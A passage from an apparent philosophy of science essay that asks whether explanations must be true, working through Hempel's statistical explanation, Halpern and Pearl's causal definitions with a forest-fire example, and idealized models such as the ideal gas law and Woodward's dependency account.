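Here R is a constant, and m and n are whole numbers, with n larger than m. Bohr supposed that the electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, which he numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The electron's energy in orbit n is −E₀/n², where E₀ is a constant. When it drops from orbit n to orbit m, the atom gives off light with the energy it has lost, E₀/m² − E₀/n². The energy of light is its frequency times a constant, h, so dividing by h gives the frequency:

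f = (E₀/h)(1/m² − 1/n²)

This is the formula that physicists had already found, with E₀/h in place of R.

Later quantum theory abandoned Bohr's orbits but kept his energy levels. The step from energy levels to frequencies does not depend on orbits, so it still explains the formula from true premises. Van Fraassen's other examples are similar. Newton was right that the moon's gravity raises the tides, and Rutherford was right that alpha particles bounce off a small, heavy nucleus. A defender of the truth condition can therefore say that the true parts of these theories do the explaining. This reply gives up the strict requirement that everything in the original explanans be true, but it does not show that a falsehood explains anything.

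If van Fraassen's examples refuted the truth condition, they would also refute its two rivals. Physicists now know that Newton's theory is false, so the theory as a whole currently fails both the consistency condition and the support condition. Yet people still say that it explains the tides. The idea of a potential explanation fits this way of talking. Van Fraassen's own proposal comes close to this, since he rewrites such remarks as claims that one fact explains another "relative to" a theory.

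Science needs some notion of this kind. Darwin argued that natural selection is true because a false theory would hardly explain so many facts as satisfactorily as it does. If "explains" already required truth, he would have been assuming his conclusion. Bertrand, in *We Need Non-Factive Metaphysical Explanation*, develops this objection for metaphysical theories, and he does not think that potential explanations solve the problem there. Metaphysical theories are usually impossible if they are false, so it is unclear what a false one would have explained if it had been true. Scientific theories rarely have this difficulty. Natural selection could have been false, and biologists can work out what it would explain without first deciding whether it is true.

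If explanations need not be true, something else has to distinguish theories that explain from those that do not. On van Fraassen's formal account, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives, and a relation that determines which answers are relevant. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) recounts Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's 1987 objection that he put no limits on this relation. Suppose someone asks why a man became rich and takes astrological influence as the relevant relation. The positions of the planets at his birth then count as a relevant answer. Requiring those positions to be correct would not exclude this answer, because an astrologer can look them up. But the truth condition does rule out the astrological explanation if the explanans has to include the claim that planets influence wealth, because that claim is false.

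Van Fraassen takes a case from the philosopher Morton Beckner in which scientific practice gives the consistency condition better support. Evolutionary biologists often explain a trait by describing conditions under which natural selection would have produced it. They explained the giraffe's long neck by supposing that food was sometimes scarce, although they had no independent knowledge of such shortages. They had shown that the account was compatible with what they knew, but not that it was highly probable. However, showing how the neck could have evolved does not show that it did evolve that way. If biologists claim only that it could have, their account can be true even if the shortages never happened.

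### Truth for explaining, evidence for asserting

A defender of the truth condition can answer all three arguments by saying that an explanation must be true, but that people need only evidence to offer one. Most fallibilists already treat knowledge this way. In a passage Norton quotes, Baron Reed says that people can know something that could have been false, but that this does not mean they can know something that is false.

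Van Fraassen anticipated this kind of reply. A realist, he wrote, could say that people have an explanation when they have an explanatory theory that they are entitled to believe is true. He thought this would merely return the two sides to their original disagreement, because he held that the only evidence for a theory's truth is evidence that it fits what people can observe. The two views still differ about some cases, such as a physicist who uses the theory of electrons but is undecided about whether electrons exist. On van Fraassen's view, she can explain why a cathode-ray tube glows. But if "because" requires truth, she asserts something she does not believe when she says that the glass glows because electrons hit it.

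The town square example shows where the truth condition, the support condition and the consistency condition differ. A tourist who knows that the office workers there take lunch at noon sees them coming out of a building and says that they are leaving because it is noon. In this example, the available evidence is whatever the tourist has seen and heard.

| The tourist's evidence | Why the workers are leaving | Truth condition | Support condition | Consistency condition |
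|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working clock reads noon | Lunch at noon | Met | Met | Met |
| A stopped clock reads noon | Lunch at noon | Met | Met | Met |
| A stopped clock reads noon | Fire drill at eleven | Not met | Met | Met |
| None about the time | Lunch at noon | Met | Not met | Met |
| None about the time | Fire drill at eleven | Not met | Not met | Met |
| A radio has just announced eleven o'clock | Fire drill at eleven | Not met | Not met | Not met |

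The two weaker conditions give different results whenever the tourist has no evidence about the time, so an objection to one need not apply to the other. Under the consistency condition, a wild guess is an explanation until someone learns enough to rule it out. The support condition avoids this, but it also excludes correct guesses. The stopped clock during the fire drill is a problem for both conditions, because the tourist's account meets them even though the workers are leaving for a different reason.

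A defender of the support condition could say that the tourist's account is an explanation for the tourist, and that the manager who ordered the drill has a different one. But then the manager would not be contradicting the tourist by saying, "No, they're leaving because of the drill." The defender could instead count everyone's evidence as available, so that the tourist's account fails. But this works only if somebody already has the missing evidence, and in science often nobody has found it yet.

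In 1729, the astronomer James Bradley explained why stars seem to shift slightly over the year. His account was well supported but partly false. The Earth moves across the path of the incoming light, which changes the direction the light seems to come from. For a star at right angles to the Earth's motion, the angle of the shift is roughly the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, or about 20 seconds of arc. Bradley derived this by combining the two speeds using the ordinary Newtonian rule. Norton explains that special relativity later showed this rule to be wrong for light, although here it gives almost exactly the right angle.

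The strict truth condition therefore implies that Bradley's account, as he gave it, was not an explanation. Under the support condition, it was an explanation in 1729 but stopped being one once physicists knew about relativity. It is more plausible that the account explained the shift then and still does, because Bradley was right that the shift depends on the Earth's motion and the speed of light. Neither condition implies this unless it allows for harmless errors in the explanans.

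John Dalton's atomic theory, first published in 1808, is closer to a lucky guess. Dalton held that elements consist of atoms, which join to form compounds. This explains why water always contains hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportion by weight. But Norton describes Dalton's methods as quite unreliable. They led him to picture a gas as a motionless pile of particles wrapped in heat. He also assumed the simplest ratio of atoms, which gave water one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, and chemists needed about half a century to establish the correct formulas. If his evidence was as weak as this suggests, under the support condition his atoms, like the infection in Semmelweis's hospital, did not yet explain anything.

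Norton stresses that scientists celebrate discoveries like Dalton's even when they know the original reasoning was flawed. He uses this to argue that it does not matter whether Dalton had knowledge as philosophers define it. But this practice also suggests that scientists care about more than the strength of the original evidence. They honor Dalton largely because, as far as they can tell, he was right about atoms.

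The disagreement is partly about words. A defender of the support condition can call the tourist's account of why the workers left "a false explanation", while a defender of the truth condition can call it "a well-supported potential explanation". They agree about why the workers left and about what the tourist had reason to believe. Norton regards "knowledge" as an honorific and thinks little depends on who receives it. But even if we drop truth from the definition of explanation, we still need the concept, because nobody can state fallibilism without distinguishing truth from support. If the tourist later asks why the workers really left, the answer has to mention the fire drill, however good the evidence of the clock was.

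## A formal model of explanation relative to what is known

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim held that what counts as an explanation does not depend on the evidence. Twenty years later Hempel accepted that it does for statistical explanations, and computer scientists have since applied a similar idea to causes in general. Their definitions are exact enough for us to calculate which accounts of an event count as explanations and how the answer changes as people learn more.

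### Hempel's statistical explanations

A statistical explanation cites a law about how often something happens. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, uses the example of Jones, who is infected with the malaria parasite. Suppose 90 percent of people with the parasite fall ill. This law and the fact that Jones is infected make it 90 percent probable that he falls ill. If he does, the law and his infection seem to explain why.

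But people who inherit the sickle-cell gene from only one parent have strong protection against malaria. Suppose that Jones is one of these carriers and that 95 percent of them stay well. Then one argument with true premises makes it highly probable that Jones falls ill, and another makes it highly probable that he stays well. Whatever happened to him, we could give a true "explanation" of it. Hempel thought this cast serious doubt on both arguments. Deductive explanations don't have this problem, because true premises cannot entail both a statement and its negation.

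Hempel's solution was to make statistical explanation relative to a class K of sentences, which contains everything that people in a given situation accept, whether or not it is true. The explanans and the explanandum must both belong to K. The explanans must also meet the *requirement of maximal specificity*: statistics about a group can explain what happened to one of its members only if K gives the same probability for every narrower group in which K places that member. (Hempel makes an exception for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone, such as the 100 percent rate of illness among people with the parasite who fall ill.)

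Suppose K also includes the fact that 95 percent of carriers with the parasite stay well. The argument from the parasite then fails the requirement, because K implies that Jones belongs to a narrower group whose chance of illness is 5 percent, not 90. The argument from the gene passes, because carriers with the parasite stay well as often as carriers in general.

As first stated, the requirement was too strong, because K would have needed to include separate statistics for brown-eyed carriers, left-handed carriers and every other group to which Jones was known to belong. Hempel's revised version covers only the groups for which K includes statistics, but K must also include a matching figure for the most specific combination of them. If K included figures for people with the parasite and for carriers, but none for people who are both, neither figure would explain what happened to Jones.

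Suppose Jones falls ill, and at first his doctors know only that he has the parasite. Relative to what they know, the parasite explains his illness. Then a blood test shows that he carries the gene. The argument from the parasite now fails the requirement and no other argument replaces it, so learning another truth has left the doctors without an explanation. Bode's formula stopped meeting the support condition because new evidence refuted it, but every premise of the doctors' original argument is still true.

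### Coffa's objection

Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, objected that statistical explanations relative to K have no true version to approximate. A deductive explanation is "well confirmed" when the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that it is a true explanation. Coffa compares this to a well-confirmed chair, which makes sense only because people already know what a chair is. But Hempel held that there are no true statistical explanations, only explanations relative to a body of knowledge. So when an argument qualifies relative to K, people who accept K cannot take this as a reason to believe that it is a true statistical explanation. Coffa asks what then makes it an explanation at all.

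Coffa reconstructs why Hempel might have thought that no true version was possible. Suppose that most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers are not, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Referring only to Texans leaves out something relevant, so a true explanation should use the narrower group of Texan philosophers. But Jones may also have been born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and the proportion of millionaires among Texan philosophers born at such moments may be different. If some narrower group always has a different proportion, no group is specific enough. People can stop at Texan philosophers only because they know nothing about the sneeze. Coffa concludes that God, who knows everything, would have no statistical explanations. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, agreed, and suspected that Hempel was tacitly assuming determinism, because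 his model treats statistical explanations as defective deductive ones.

Coffa proposed counting a property as relevant only if a law of nature connects it to the outcome. No law connects sneezing mandarins with wealth, so the sneeze would be irrelevant even if the proportions differed. Railton (1978) similarly based probabilistic explanation on objective tendencies in things. He defines a lawfully indeterministic system as one in which a complete description of the present state and all the true laws together fix the probabilities of what happens next. If a radioactive atom is such a system, no further fact about its present state would change its chance of decaying, and a statement of that chance can be true regardless of what anyone knows.

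Coffa's objection is convincing against Hempel's model, but it does not refute the support condition in general, since "true explanation" has a clear meaning for deductive explanations.

### Gärdenfors and surprise

Hempel treated only statistical explanations as relative to knowledge. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that whether a set of sentences explains a fact always depends on a knowledge situation. On his view, people ask for an explanation when something they know surprises them, and a good answer makes it less surprising.

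Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out the exact definition he gave in 1988. Let E be the fact to be explained. The person asking already knows E, so its probability for them is 1 and nothing can raise it. Gärdenfors therefore considers what they would believe if they gave up E and changed their other beliefs as little as possible. Let P⁻ stand for their probabilities in that reduced state and P for their actual ones. Then X explains E if:

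1. P⁻(E given X) > P⁻(E), so that learning X would have made E less surprising; and
2. P(X) < 1, so that the person does not already know X.

For example, someone asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. A stranger who knows that asbestos causes cancer learns something from hearing that he worked with it for years. A close friend already knows about his job and needs to hear instead that asbestos causes cancer. The definition does not require X to be true.

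Gärdenfors's account also counts too many things as explanations. A falling barometer raises the probability of rain, so for someone who hasn't looked at the barometer, its fall would explain the rain. Gärdenfors had a separate definition of causal explanation for such cases, but Chajewska and Halpern show that other problems remain. For almost any statement F whose truth the person doesn't know, such as "the coin landed heads", "E and F" explains E as powerfully as anything could, because it makes E certain. Páez (2009) argues in *Artificial explanations* that Gärdenfors's account also conflicts with how scientists explain things.

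### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the idea that explanation depends on what a person knows, but they replaced raising the probability with causing. They describe a possible *situation* by stating which factors are present and how each depends on the others. A person's knowledge is the set K of situations that the person has not ruled out. X explains E relative to K if it meets four clauses:

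1. E is true in every situation in K.
2. In every situation in K where X is true, X is a cause of E.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, which means that no part of X would meet the second clause by itself.
4. X is true in at least one situation in K and false in at least one other.

The fourth clause includes the consistency condition, since X is true in at least one situation in K exactly when nothing the person knows rules it out. It also requires that the person not already know X. None of the clauses requires X to be true in the actual world. Halpern and Pearl say that people usually expect this of an explanation and that the requirement would be easy to add, but they leave it out.

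However, this definition of explanation still depends on causation, and they define causation so that X causes E in a situation only if X and E are both true there. What caused E in the actual situation therefore doesn't depend on K, so Coffa's objection to Hempel does not apply to them. An explanation relative to K is a statement that may be true and, if true, would be a cause of E.

### A forest fire

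Suppose that only lightning or arson can burn down a certain forest, and that either is enough. In any summer, the chance of lightning is 0.1 and the chance of arson is 0.02, independently of each other. The chance that neither happens is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the chance of a fire is 0.118. When an investigator learns that the forest has burned, she can rule out the case with neither cause and divide the chances of the other three cases by 0.118.

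| Situation | Before the fire | After the fire | After ruling out lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.882 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightning alone | 0.098 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Arson alone | 0.018 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 |

After the fire, the probability of lightning is 0.83 + 0.02 = 0.85, and that of arson is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. Both count as explanations. Lightning strikes in two of the three remaining situations and not in the other. When it strikes alone, it causes the fire. When there is arson as well, the forest would have burned without the lightning, but Halpern and Pearl still count lightning as a cause because it would have made the difference if there had been no arsonist. The same reasoning applies to arson.

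Lightning and arson are compatible, since both may have happened. "Lightning alone" and "arson alone" cannot both be true, though the investigator cannot rule out either. The definition does not count them as explanations here, because the word "alone" is superfluous under the third clause. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, incompatible accounts do qualify. Someone knows that there were electrical storms before a forest fire, but not whether they came in May only, in June only or in both months. Each of these three possibilities counts as an explanation of the fire, although only one can be true.

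As with the rival theories of cathode rays, a person can consistently say that each of these accounts may be right, but not that each correctly says why the fire happened. The number of explanations also grows with the number of possibilities. If ten independent causes could each have burned the forest and the investigator has ruled out none, she has ten explanations.

Suppose records from lightning detectors rule out a strike. The only situation left is the one with arson alone, so the probability of arson rises from 0.17 to 1. Lightning stops qualifying as an explanation because it is false in that situation. Arson stops qualifying too, because the investigator knows whatever is true in every remaining situation. Under this model, nothing explains the fire to her once she has found out what caused it.

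The result is stranger if the detectors confirm a strike. The remaining situations are lightning alone and lightning together with arson, with prior chances of 0.098 and 0.002, so the probability of arson falls back to 0.02. Lightning no longer qualifies as an explanation because the investigator already knows about it. That leaves only arson, which still qualifies because it may also have happened, even though it is 98 percent likely to be false.

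Halpern and Pearl anticipated part of this problem. They acknowledge that people who discover a fact often say, "Aha! That explains why B happened." They answer that the fact explains B relative to what people knew before the discovery. But an explanation can still be an explanation even if it is useless to someone who already knows about the lightning and so learns nothing from hearing about it.

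### What Halpern changed

Halpern revised the definition in his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, and Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, restates the new version. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, identify three differences from the 2005 version:

- E no longer has to be true in every situation in K. Instead, bringing about X must be enough to produce E in every one of them. If the wood were so wet that a fire needed both lightning and a dropped match, neither would explain the fire by itself.
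- X no longer has to include a complete cause of E, as long as some part of X belongs to one. Halpern had also changed his definition of causation, so that when lightning and a match are each enough and both occur, the cause is the two together.
- X may already be known. Halpern calls an explanation "nontrivial" if the person could not have inferred it just from learning E, but a trivial explanation is still an explanation.

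This removes the strange results in the forest example. Arson is a trivial explanation of the fire when the detectors rule out lightning, and lightning is one when they confirm it. The drawback is that the fire also counts as a trivial explanation of itself, which the 2005 definition prevented.

The new version still does not require X to be true. A later amendment by Borner, which McAreavey and Liu also describe, comes closer to requiring it. Borner separates potential explanations from "actual" ones, which must be true in every situation the person considers possible. While the investigator considers both lightning and arson possible, neither is an actual explanation of the fire. Arson becomes one when the investigator rules out lightning, but under the 2005 clauses it stops being an explanation at that point.

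Even this guarantees truth only if K includes the situation that actually occurred. Halpern and Pearl point out that K must include that situation if it represents what a person knows, but not if it represents only what the person believes. If the investigator wrongly believes that only lightning or arson can burn the forest, she may treat arson as an actual explanation of a fire that a campfire started.

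### Ranking by probability

Halpern and Pearl suggest ranking explanations partly by their probability, which puts lightning, at 0.85, well ahead of arson, at 0.17. It may not matter that several explanations qualify if people can say which is best, but ranking arson lower does not stop it from being an explanation.

Setting a minimum probability would exclude it, and this amounts to adopting the support condition. Suppose the minimum is 0.8. In 1,000 summers like this one there would be about 118 fires, of which 100 would involve lightning and 18 would be due to arson alone. With no further evidence, an investigator who always answered "lightning" would be wrong about 18 of them. Lightning would explain all 118 fires under the support condition, including the 18 in which it never struck, but only the other 100 under the truth condition.

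Probability is also a poor guide to how much an account explains. In Halpern and Pearl's example, an investigator thinks there is a very small chance that the forest burned in some gas other than oxygen. Because the presence of oxygen is then not quite certain, it counts as a very good partial explanation of the fire, and it is far more probable than lightning. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a measure of explanatory power. For a complete explanation, this is the probability, before anyone learns of the fire, that the forest would burn given that explanation. It is only about 0.12 for oxygen, since forests nearly always have oxygen and rarely burn. It is 1 for both lightning and arson, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

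Power and probability can also conflict. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan, and someone suggests that she got it on vacation in the Canary Islands. She might have had cloudy weather there and gone to a tanning salon, so the vacation is only a partial explanation. Adding that it was sunny there makes the explanation complete but less probable, because both claims must then be true. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to resolve this conflict.

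A ranking also depends on which causes people have thought of. Suppose the investigator realizes that a campfire could also have burned the forest, with an independent chance of 0.05 each summer. The chance of a fire is now 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.162. Given that the forest burned, the probability of lightning is 0.1 ÷ 0.162, or about 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a campfire and 0.12 for arson. Lightning still ranks first, but its probability is now below the minimum of 0.8, so under the support condition it no longer explains the fire, even though she has found no new evidence in the forest.

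## Explanations that contain known falsehoods

Scientists also explain things with assumptions they know to be false, whereas an investigator who suspects lightning may turn out to be right. Astronomers treat planets as perfect spheres, and biologists treat populations as infinitely large. Such idealizations fail the truth condition, and they also fail its two rivals because scientists know the assumptions are false.

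These explanations fail even if we only require them to be "true for all we know", because we know they contain a false assumption. Anyone who wants to count them as explanations must either show that the false assumption is not really part of the explanans or allow an explanans to contain some falsehoods.

### Two gas laws

The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant, which is 0.0821 when pressure is in atmospheres and volume in liters. Jones points out in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the law is exactly true of a gas whose molecules are points that do not interact.

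Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, show where this assumption enters. Physicists derive the pressure from Z, a weighted count of the states that all N molecules can be in together. If the molecules ignore one another, doubling the volume doubles the number of places open to each of them, so Z is proportional to Vᴺ. The pressure is then

P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law. If the molecules attract one another, the states open to each depend on where all the others are, and the simple factor Vᴺ disappears.

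Real molecules attract one another and take up space. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the derivation. Without some interaction between its molecules, a gas would never settle into an equilibrium with a definite pressure and temperature.

The van der Waals equation allows for both effects:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a reflects the attraction between molecules, and b reflects the space they take up. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 and b about 0.0427 in the units above. For one mole of the gas at 300 kelvins in a one-liter bottle, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. In the van der Waals equation, the size of the molecules raises this to 25.7, and their attraction then lowers it by 3.6, to 22.1.

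| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Excess of the ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 liter | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 11% |
| 24.6 liters | 1.001 atm | 0.996 atm | 0.4% |

At 24.6 liters, the ideal gas law gets nearly everything right. It implies that halving the volume doubles the pressure, while the van der Waals equation implies that the pressure rises by a factor of 1.99. At one liter, the van der Waals factor is only 1.78. But the ideal law is still nearly right about the effect of heating at that volume. Warming the bottle to 330 kelvins raises the pressure by 2.5 atmospheres according to the ideal law and 2.6 according to the van der Waals equation.

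Potochnik distinguishes the ideal gas law from the assumption behind it. The law is approximately true of carbon dioxide at 24.6 liters, but the assumption that molecules are points that never interact is false of carbon dioxide at any volume.

### Keeping falsehoods out of the explanans

Pincock defends the truth condition in full. Scientists do not assert an assumption they know is false, so Pincock thinks it need not be one of the statements that explain. It may instead help to specify the model, or the feature of the gas that the scientist wants to explain. There is often a less specific truth behind the false assumption, such as that the size and attraction of the molecules have little effect on the pressure. Frigg and Nguyen (2019), in *Mirrors without warnings*, defend truth in a related way. They describe a conflict between three claims: that acceptable science must be true, that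 we must take it literally, and that much of it is not literally true. They resolve the conflict by giving up the claim that we must take acceptable science literally.

It is hard to see how an assumption could do this without describing the gas at all. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson raises this objection to the view that idealizations neither represent nor misrepresent anything. Potochnik's example is the use of game theory to explain cooperation between organisms. Biologists assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, although real inheritance works through genes. Potochnik thinks this assumption misrepresents the organisms informatively, because it indicates that their actual system of inheritance does not stop them from fitting the pattern. Pincock could answer that this information is true and belongs to the explanation, while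 the false sentence only conveys it. But then the explanation is not quite what the biologists wrote, and someone has to extract it from their text.

In a passage that Bokulich (2016) quotes in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, Michael Strevens proposes dividing an idealized model into two parts. One contains the factors that make a difference to the explanandum. The other is false if read literally, but it points to factors that make no difference. On this view, setting the forces between molecules to zero is a vivid way of conveying that they do not matter. That is nearly true at 24.6 liters, where replacing the carbon dioxide with helium, whose atoms attract one another far less, changes the van der Waals pressure by only half a percent. At one liter, the same replacement changes the pressure by 14 percent.

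In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik objects that scientists also idealize factors that do make a difference. She thinks the ideal gas law can explain a gas's pressure even when forces between molecules shift the pressure somewhat from the predicted value. Similarly, biologists assume an infinite population to ignore genetic drift, the effect of chance on which traits spread. They do so even when drift has affected the outcome, as long as it has not overwhelmed natural selection. Strevens could reply by stating the explanandum less exactly, since the forces make no difference to whether the pressure in the one-liter bottle is above 20 atmospheres.

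That reply requires a model that separates cleanly into an accurate part and a false but harmless part. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many models do not. Scientists often adopt false assumptions because they make a mathematical technique usable, and the results then depend on all the assumptions together. The factor Vᴺ seems to be an example, since the whole derivation of the gas law depends on it.

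The gas law does separate, however, if we start from a better theory. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, use the virial expansion, which corrects the law term by term:

PV/(NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + ...

B covers interactions between pairs of molecules, C covers interactions among three, and so on. The van der Waals constants for carbon dioxide make the B term about −0.10 at one liter and −0.004 at 24.6 liters. A physicist can therefore start with molecules that do interact and show that at low density their interactions hardly affect the pressure. The false assumption that molecules don't interact leads to the same result with less work.

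Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the falsehood is merely convenient, and that only the approximately true parts of an idealized account have epistemic value. This fits Khalifa's general view that approximate truth is enough. To show that a falsehood can help people reach a truth without having epistemic value, they imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished him. The pretense helps these people, but it would be odd to credit it with any scientific value.

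Khalifa himself raised some of the best objections to this view in the earlier paper, which he wrote with Doyle and others. They doubted that "particles do not interact" is even approximately true. "It is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01, but the claim about particles is not close to true of a gas in any similar sense, because more than a few of the molecules interact. They also pointed out that deriving the ideal gas law from the virial expansion requires another idealization, that the volume and the number of molecules approach infinity. And they counted ease of calculation as part of understanding, though Khalifa no longer thinks it has epistemic value.

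The objection about infinity is weaker than it looks, because no real gas obeys the law exactly. An explanation only has to show why carbon dioxide at 24.6 liters comes within half a percent of the law, and the virial expansion shows this for a finite container. The doubt about approximate truth is more serious, but it depends on which claim we assess. The claim that molecules do not interact is false, but it is approximately true that, at low density, the pressure does not depend on their interactions.

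### Letting falsehoods in

Catherine Elgin rejects the demand for truth more openly. She argues that "felicitous falsehoods" are a permanent part of scientific understanding because they bring out patterns that would otherwise be hard to see. On her view, an assumption need only be "true enough", meaning that we can safely neglect its distance from the truth given the role it plays. As Potochnik summarizes the view, pointlike molecules are acceptable as an assumption behind the gas law but not as the central claim of a theory of what gases are.

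Sullivan and Khalifa reply that making something stand out has epistemic value only if that thing is true, since an illusion or a prejudice can be just as striking as a careful result. Potochnik objects instead that "true enough" must also depend on the question. The assumption that a population is infinite is equally false whether a biologist is studying natural selection or drift, but it is useful only for studying selection.

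Bokulich is more specific, requiring that a useful falsehood correctly show what the phenomenon depends on. Oceanographers explain the tides by the moon's gravitational force, which pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. According to general relativity, there is no such force, only curved spacetime. Yet when Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography*, she found no article on tides that mentioned general relativity. She regards the force as a fiction that nevertheless explains the tides because it meets her condition.

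The tidal effect of a body is proportional to its mass divided by the cube of its distance. The sun has about 27 million times the moon's mass and is about 390 times as far away. Since 390 cubed is about 59 million, the sun's tidal effect is a little under half the moon's. Physicists have checked the fiction of a Newtonian gravitational force against relativity and found it a good approximation for slow-moving matter in weak gravity. Bokulich calls a fiction that has passed such a check "credentialed".

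Bokulich has also argued that some fictions give an understanding that the accurate theory does not. A quantum particle in a stadium-shaped enclosure turns up most often near a few of the paths that a bouncing ball would follow, although it has no definite path itself. Bokulich thinks physicists understand this pattern better through the fictional paths than by solving the quantum equations numerically, because they can use the paths to answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Sullivan and Khalifa object that she never names a question that can be answered with the paths but not with the equations. They also note that she requires a "translation key" from an explanatory fiction to the underlying facts. If every explanatory fiction needs such a key, these fictions seem to explain only to the extent that they represent something approximately true.

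In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik says that defenders of the truth condition should have to show what we gain by playing down the contribution of idealizations. Philosophers have instead treated the condition as the obvious view, to be given up only under pressure. She argues that idealizations help *because* they are false. Adding the genetics of inheritance to the account of cooperation would make it more accurate, but it would hide a pattern that bacteria and governments share. This also explains why scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, and why they explain the same phenomenon in different ways for different purposes. If they aimed to get as close to the truth as possible, they would replace the simpler accounts.

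This is a good argument against requiring explanations to include as much truth as possible, but the truth condition requires only that what they state be true. They can still leave things out. "At this density, halving the volume will double the pressure to within one percent" is true, although it omits almost everything about the molecules.

Potochnik still requires explanations to be accurate, in that the pattern an explanation describes must really be present in the phenomenon. Brandelet, in *Can fiction and veritism go hand in hand?*, replies that this reintroduces a truth requirement, because calling a pattern real implies some correspondence with the world. Potochnik anticipates a similar point and accepts that idealized accounts can be true of patterns, but she denies that this makes them true of the phenomena. For example, it is approximately true that a gas behaves as if its molecules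 were noninteracting points, but false that they are. However, the claim about halving the volume is about the gas itself, so at least some of these truths concern the phenomenon as well as the pattern.

### What has to be right

These philosophers disagree about whether the false assumption belongs to the explanation, but not about how carbon dioxide behaves. All of them want an explanation to get something right about the gas. Woodward (2024), in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, specifies what. Within the domain where someone applies an explanation, two things must be at least approximately right:

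1. the dependency relations, which are facts about how one quantity would change if another were changed; and
2. the values of the quantities that go into those relations.

Claims about what the underlying entities are matter much less.

The ideal gas law meets the first requirement for carbon dioxide at 24.6 liters, because the pressure depends on temperature and volume in almost the way the law implies. The second requirement concerns the particular case. If a faulty thermometer reads 330 kelvins when the gas is at 300, someone who cites the 330 figure to explain the pressure has given a bad explanation, even if the law is good.

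Woodward also wants the domain to be one that scientists can specify independently of where the theory works, such as weak gravitational fields for Newton's theory. Otherwise, a defender of any formula could say that its domain is wherever it works.

Woodward gives two main reasons for his view. The first is that virtually every known theory is only approximately right, and only within some domain. If a theory had to be strictly true to explain anything, science would contain hardly any explanations, and the concept of explanation would be of little use for understanding it. The second is that claims about dependencies tend to survive changes of theory better than claims about entities. Thomson was wrong to think of electrons as classical particles spread evenly through the atom, but he was right about how electric and magnetic fields affect them. If explanations had to be right about entities,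 scientists could seldom be confident that they had one.

The first reason is stronger. The second resembles the argument from the bare library and shares its weakness, since a requirement can be correct even if people find it hard to tell when they have met it.

Woodward offers no general measure of how close an approximation must be, and he doubts that there is one. The acceptable error depends on the question, as the one-liter bottle shows. An error of 11 percent hardly matters if the question is why a sealed bottle bursts in a fire. But someone who measured the pressure at 22.1 atmospheres and used the ideal law to calculate the amount of gas inside would get 0.9 moles instead of one, so the law is not accurate enough to explain why a refill came up a tenth short.

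Woodward's account also handles some earlier cases well. Bradley's explanation of the yearly shift of the stars counts as an explanation because he had the dependencies almost exactly right. Bode's formula doesn't explain the planets' distances, even for Uranus, whose distance it gets nearly right. It ties each planet's distance to its place in a sequence, so if Mars disappeared and Jupiter moved up one place, the formula would put Jupiter at 2.8 times the Earth's distance from the sun instead of 5.2. Nobody thinks Jupiter's orbit depends on Mars in that way. These verdicts do not change when astronomers learn more. Woodward therefore keeps a truth condition but applies it to fewer of the statements in an explanans.

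### Light without an ether

Nineteenth-century optics is a good test, because physicists understood a great deal about how light behaves while believing that it was a vibration in the ether. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel used this picture to work out how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the fraction is

((n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ measure how much each material slows light. The value is about 1 for air, 1.33 for water and 1.5 for ordinary glass. A glass surface in air therefore reflects (0.5/2.5)², or 4 percent. In water it reflects only about 0.4 percent, which helps explain why a clean glass is hard to see at the bottom of a sink. Physicists now derive the same formula from electromagnetic theory, without an ether.

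If Fresnel's explanans includes the statement that light is a vibration in the ether, it fails the strict truth condition. It also fails the consistency and support conditions today, although it may have met both in 1850. Woodward's account seems to give the right result. It implies that Fresnel's explanation of the reflection worked then and still works, because the amount of reflected light depends on the two materials as he said.

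But the ether did matter in some explanations. If light travels through an ether at a fixed speed, its speed as measured on Earth should depend on how the Earth is moving through the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and did not find it. A claim about an entity can therefore imply a dependency relation, and Woodward's first requirement then applies to that claim. This means we cannot always separate an explanans's statements about entities, which may be false, from its statements about dependencies, which must be true. Woodward can limit Fresnel's account to the reflection of light at the surfaces of materials, where the Earth's motion makes no noticeable difference.

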